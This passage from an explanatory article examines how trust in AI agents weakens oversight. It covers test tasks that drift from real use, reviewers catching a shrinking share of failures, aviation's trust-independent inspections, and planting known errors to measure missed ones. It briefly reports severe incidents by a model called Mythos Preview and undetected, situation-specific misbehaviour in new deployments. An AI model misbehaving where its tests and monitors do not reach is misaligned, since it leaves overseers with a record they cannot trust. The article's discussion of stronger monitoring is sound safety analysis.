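The test tasks must also resemble the real ones, and they tend to become less alike as a company comes to trust an agent. The company tests the agent on the jobs it has in mind, the agent does well, and the company then gives it different jobs with wider access. The earlier results are weak evidence of how the agent will behave in the new jobs. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview, whose severe incidents occurred during long sessions on networked computers, which were hard to reproduce in the company's automated tests. Anthropic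 acknowledges that testing generally can't cover every way people might use a model. It thinks the main remaining risk from undetected, situation-specific misbehavior is in new kinds of use, such as running the model inside unfamiliar software.

For these reasons, Verma and Tkeshelashvili want developers to depend less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. Deployment would provide far more runs than any laboratory could, and more realistic ones. But a failure adds to the evidence only if somebody notices it. In the opening example, people noticed eight of the old agent's ten failures per 1,000 tasks. The new agent fails once per 1,000 tasks, and people notice a tenth of its failures, or 0.1 per 1,000 tasks. The new agent therefore looks 80 times more reliable than the old one, when it is only ten times more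 reliable. The company may then relax its checks further, which would make the agent's record look even better.

### How aviation kept checking

Greater use doesn't have to cancel the gain from fewer failures. Airlines carry more than ten times as many passengers as they did in 1970, and jets have become far more automated, yet fewer people die in airliner crashes in a typical year. In the formula, $N$ grew, but the failure rate fell by a larger factor.

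Part of the explanation is that aviation checks don't depend on how much anyone trusts the aircraft. Mechanics inspect it at fixed intervals, even if it has flown perfectly since the last inspection. Pilots must regularly show in a simulator that they can handle emergencies they may never meet in the air. Flight recorders and confidential reporting schemes reveal problems that harmed nobody, and independent investigators publish what they learn from accidents. The law requires most of this, even if an airline grows complacent.

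These measures don't eliminate the problems Bainbridge described. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and its autopilot disconnected. The crew, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. All 228 people on board died. Accidents like this are rare enough that automation has almost certainly prevented many more deaths than it has caused, but they show why pilots still need to practice the work the autopilot normally does.

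Companies that use AI agents could copy some of this by requiring review of certain actions however good the agent's record is, and by having staff do part of the work unaided to keep their skills. They could also plant harmless errors among the agent's outputs, as researchers did with dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers. Someone who reviews 1,000 tasks from an agent with a 0.1% failure rate will see about one real error. Planting 20 more gives the reviewer something to find and lets the company measure how many they miss instead of guessing at $u$. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures would make operators distrust it, but reviewers who know the company plants errors should have less reason to blame the agent for them.

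Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a type's long record still applies to the planes in use. This advantage would be harder to copy in AI because companies replace their models every few months. A user who stopped checking because of the old model's record may not start again when a new one arrives.
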